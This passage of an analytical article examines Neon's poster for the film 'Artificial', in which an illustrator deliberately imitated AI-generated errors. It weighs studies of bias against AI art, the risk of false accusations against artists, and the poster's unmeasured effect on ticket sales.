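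*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports the same preference, based on six experiments with 2,965 people in all. People valued art less when it was labelled as AI art, even if they said they could not tell it from human art. They also valued it less when they believed a person had made it with AI. A studio that uses AI for only part of a poster might therefore lose much of the goodwill that human work earns, which gives it a reason to avoid AI completely or not disclose it.

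In these experiments, people also thought human art more creative when they compared it with art labelled as AI-made. Neon's campaign encourages a similar comparison, since viewers first think of AI slop and then learn that an illustrator painted every mistake on purpose. The similarity is limited, though, because the people in the experiments compared different pictures under different labels, whereas Neon's viewers change their minds about a single picture that is meant to look wrong.

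The preference seems to depend more on the label than on what people see. In the earlier experiment by van Hees and colleagues, people who did not know where pictures came from tended to prefer the AI ones. So a human-made label can improve people's opinion of a picture even if they would have liked an AI version just as much.

Whether this changes what people buy is much less certain. Abel (2025) tested this with real money in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works, yet new study suggests that's not quite true*. More than 650 Americans received $3.50 each to read and assess a short story that ChatGPT had written. Half knew this, and the other half believed that the author Jason Brown had written it. Halfway through the story, the researchers asked participants how much of their payment they would give up, and how long they would spend on a dull typing task,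 to read the rest.

Those who knew about the AI found the story more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much money and time as the others. Almost 40% of the participants later said they would have paid less for an AI story, which suggests that many misjudged their own behaviour.

The result is a limited guide to cinema ticket sales. Readers halfway through a story may want to know how it ends more than they dislike AI, and the sums were small. But a poster's label should affect purchases even less than a story's, because ticket buyers are paying for the film, not the poster. "Spider-Man: Brand New Day" passed $2 billion in ticket sales in the same week as the dispute over its art book. Most of that money came in before anyone had complained, so the total is weak evidence of how the complaints affected sales, but it does show that such pictures play only a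 small part in a hit.

Artists have the same doubt about their own customers. Joseph Clark, who keeps AI out of the animation company Oh Studio, directed a protest film against technology companies' use of artists' work, and it went viral in the summer of 2026. Cowan (2026), in *Joseph Clark on why he's keeping AI out of Oh Studio*, welcomed the film's success but wondered whether clients on tight budgets would pay for slower work. Clark's answer is to keep costs down by having no office or salaried staff, which suggests that even he does not expect goodwill towards human work to be enough to support him.

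### Was the joke worth making?

The best argument for the campaign is that, as Il Post observed, it got people to notice a film poster. Almost every article about the poster also had to explain who Altman is and what happened to him in 2023, so people who read about the joke also learned what the film is about. Someone can still enjoy finding the upside-down plane and never think about the film again.

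Some of this attention probably sells few tickets, though it is good for Neon's reputation and for Gravillis. Fear wrote for the poster section of a design website, and Reason Why's readers work in marketing.

The joke also suits this film better than it would most others. On a poster for a romantic comedy, a sunken bridge would only look badly made. Critics who had seen "Artificial" might object that it is much more about ambition and friendship than technology, so viewers will not quite get the AI satire that the poster advertises. This is a fair warning, but posters often advertise a film's premise rather than its mood, and Altman and San Francisco appear in both the poster and the film.

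Neon deserves some credit for naming its illustrator. Few filmgoers could name the person who painted any recent poster, and this campaign put Thompson's name in the press in several countries. He shares the attention with the joke, and people who know only this picture have seen him imitate bad work. He was already successful, so publicizing him does less for the profession than publicizing a newcomer might have. He still fared much better than Benn Jordan's illustrator, Steve, whose surname Jordan withheld because of false accusations.

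Those accusations raise a more serious objection. The poster rewards people for finding AI errors in a human-made picture, and some of them may go on to search the work of artists who planted none. An illustrator accused because of an awkwardly painted hand has no making-of video or publicity department to answer with. People who know the whole story, however, have learned that a strange detail does not prove that AI made a picture, which should make them slower to accuse. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but it probably depends on how many people heard the explanation.

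Many people will not realize that the poster only imitates AI. A screenshot of the poster does not include the video or its caption, and the label is easy to miss. Someone who scrolls past will think that Neon used AI badly and that Thompson's work is slop. Neon could have made the label larger, but that would have given away the imitation. The company accepted a misunderstanding that it could easily correct. A freelancer would be unwise to try the same trick without a distributor's help.

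The campaign may also have given careless studios a new excuse, which is to claim that an error such as a three-doored car was deliberate. A24's source came close to making this excuse in 2024 by presenting the pictures as part of the film's "what if", although the source admitted that they were AI-made. The excuse is only believable if the company can identify the artist and show a record of the work, as Neon at least partly did.

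Finally, "human-made" could become an empty sales phrase, like "natural" on food packaging. In August, Cox already expected the handmade signs to "go stale fast". Customers cannot check most such claims, and companies have an incentive to use the phrase loosely. A label would be more useful if it named the artist and stated whether anyone had used AI at any stage, as the credits of "Heretic" do for a whole film. Neon's campaign names the artist but does not include such a statement about AI.

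### No sign yet of an effect on ticket sales

Nothing published so far shows that the poster has sold any tickets, and there will be no box-office figures until the film opens at Christmas. The reports on the poster include no view or share counts and no survey of interest in the film, so its reach can be judged only from impressions such as Il Post's and from the number of articles about it.

The opening figures will not show whether the poster helped sell tickets, because by then people will also have seen two trailers, heard about Amazon's withdrawal and read reviews, and the film may have won or missed award nominations. Neon could have tested the poster separately by showing it in online advertisements to two randomly chosen groups, with a prominent human-made label for one group only, and comparing how many people in each bought tickets. A third group with an ordinary portrait of Garfield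 would have shown whether the imitation errors helped. If Neon ran such a test, it has not published the results.
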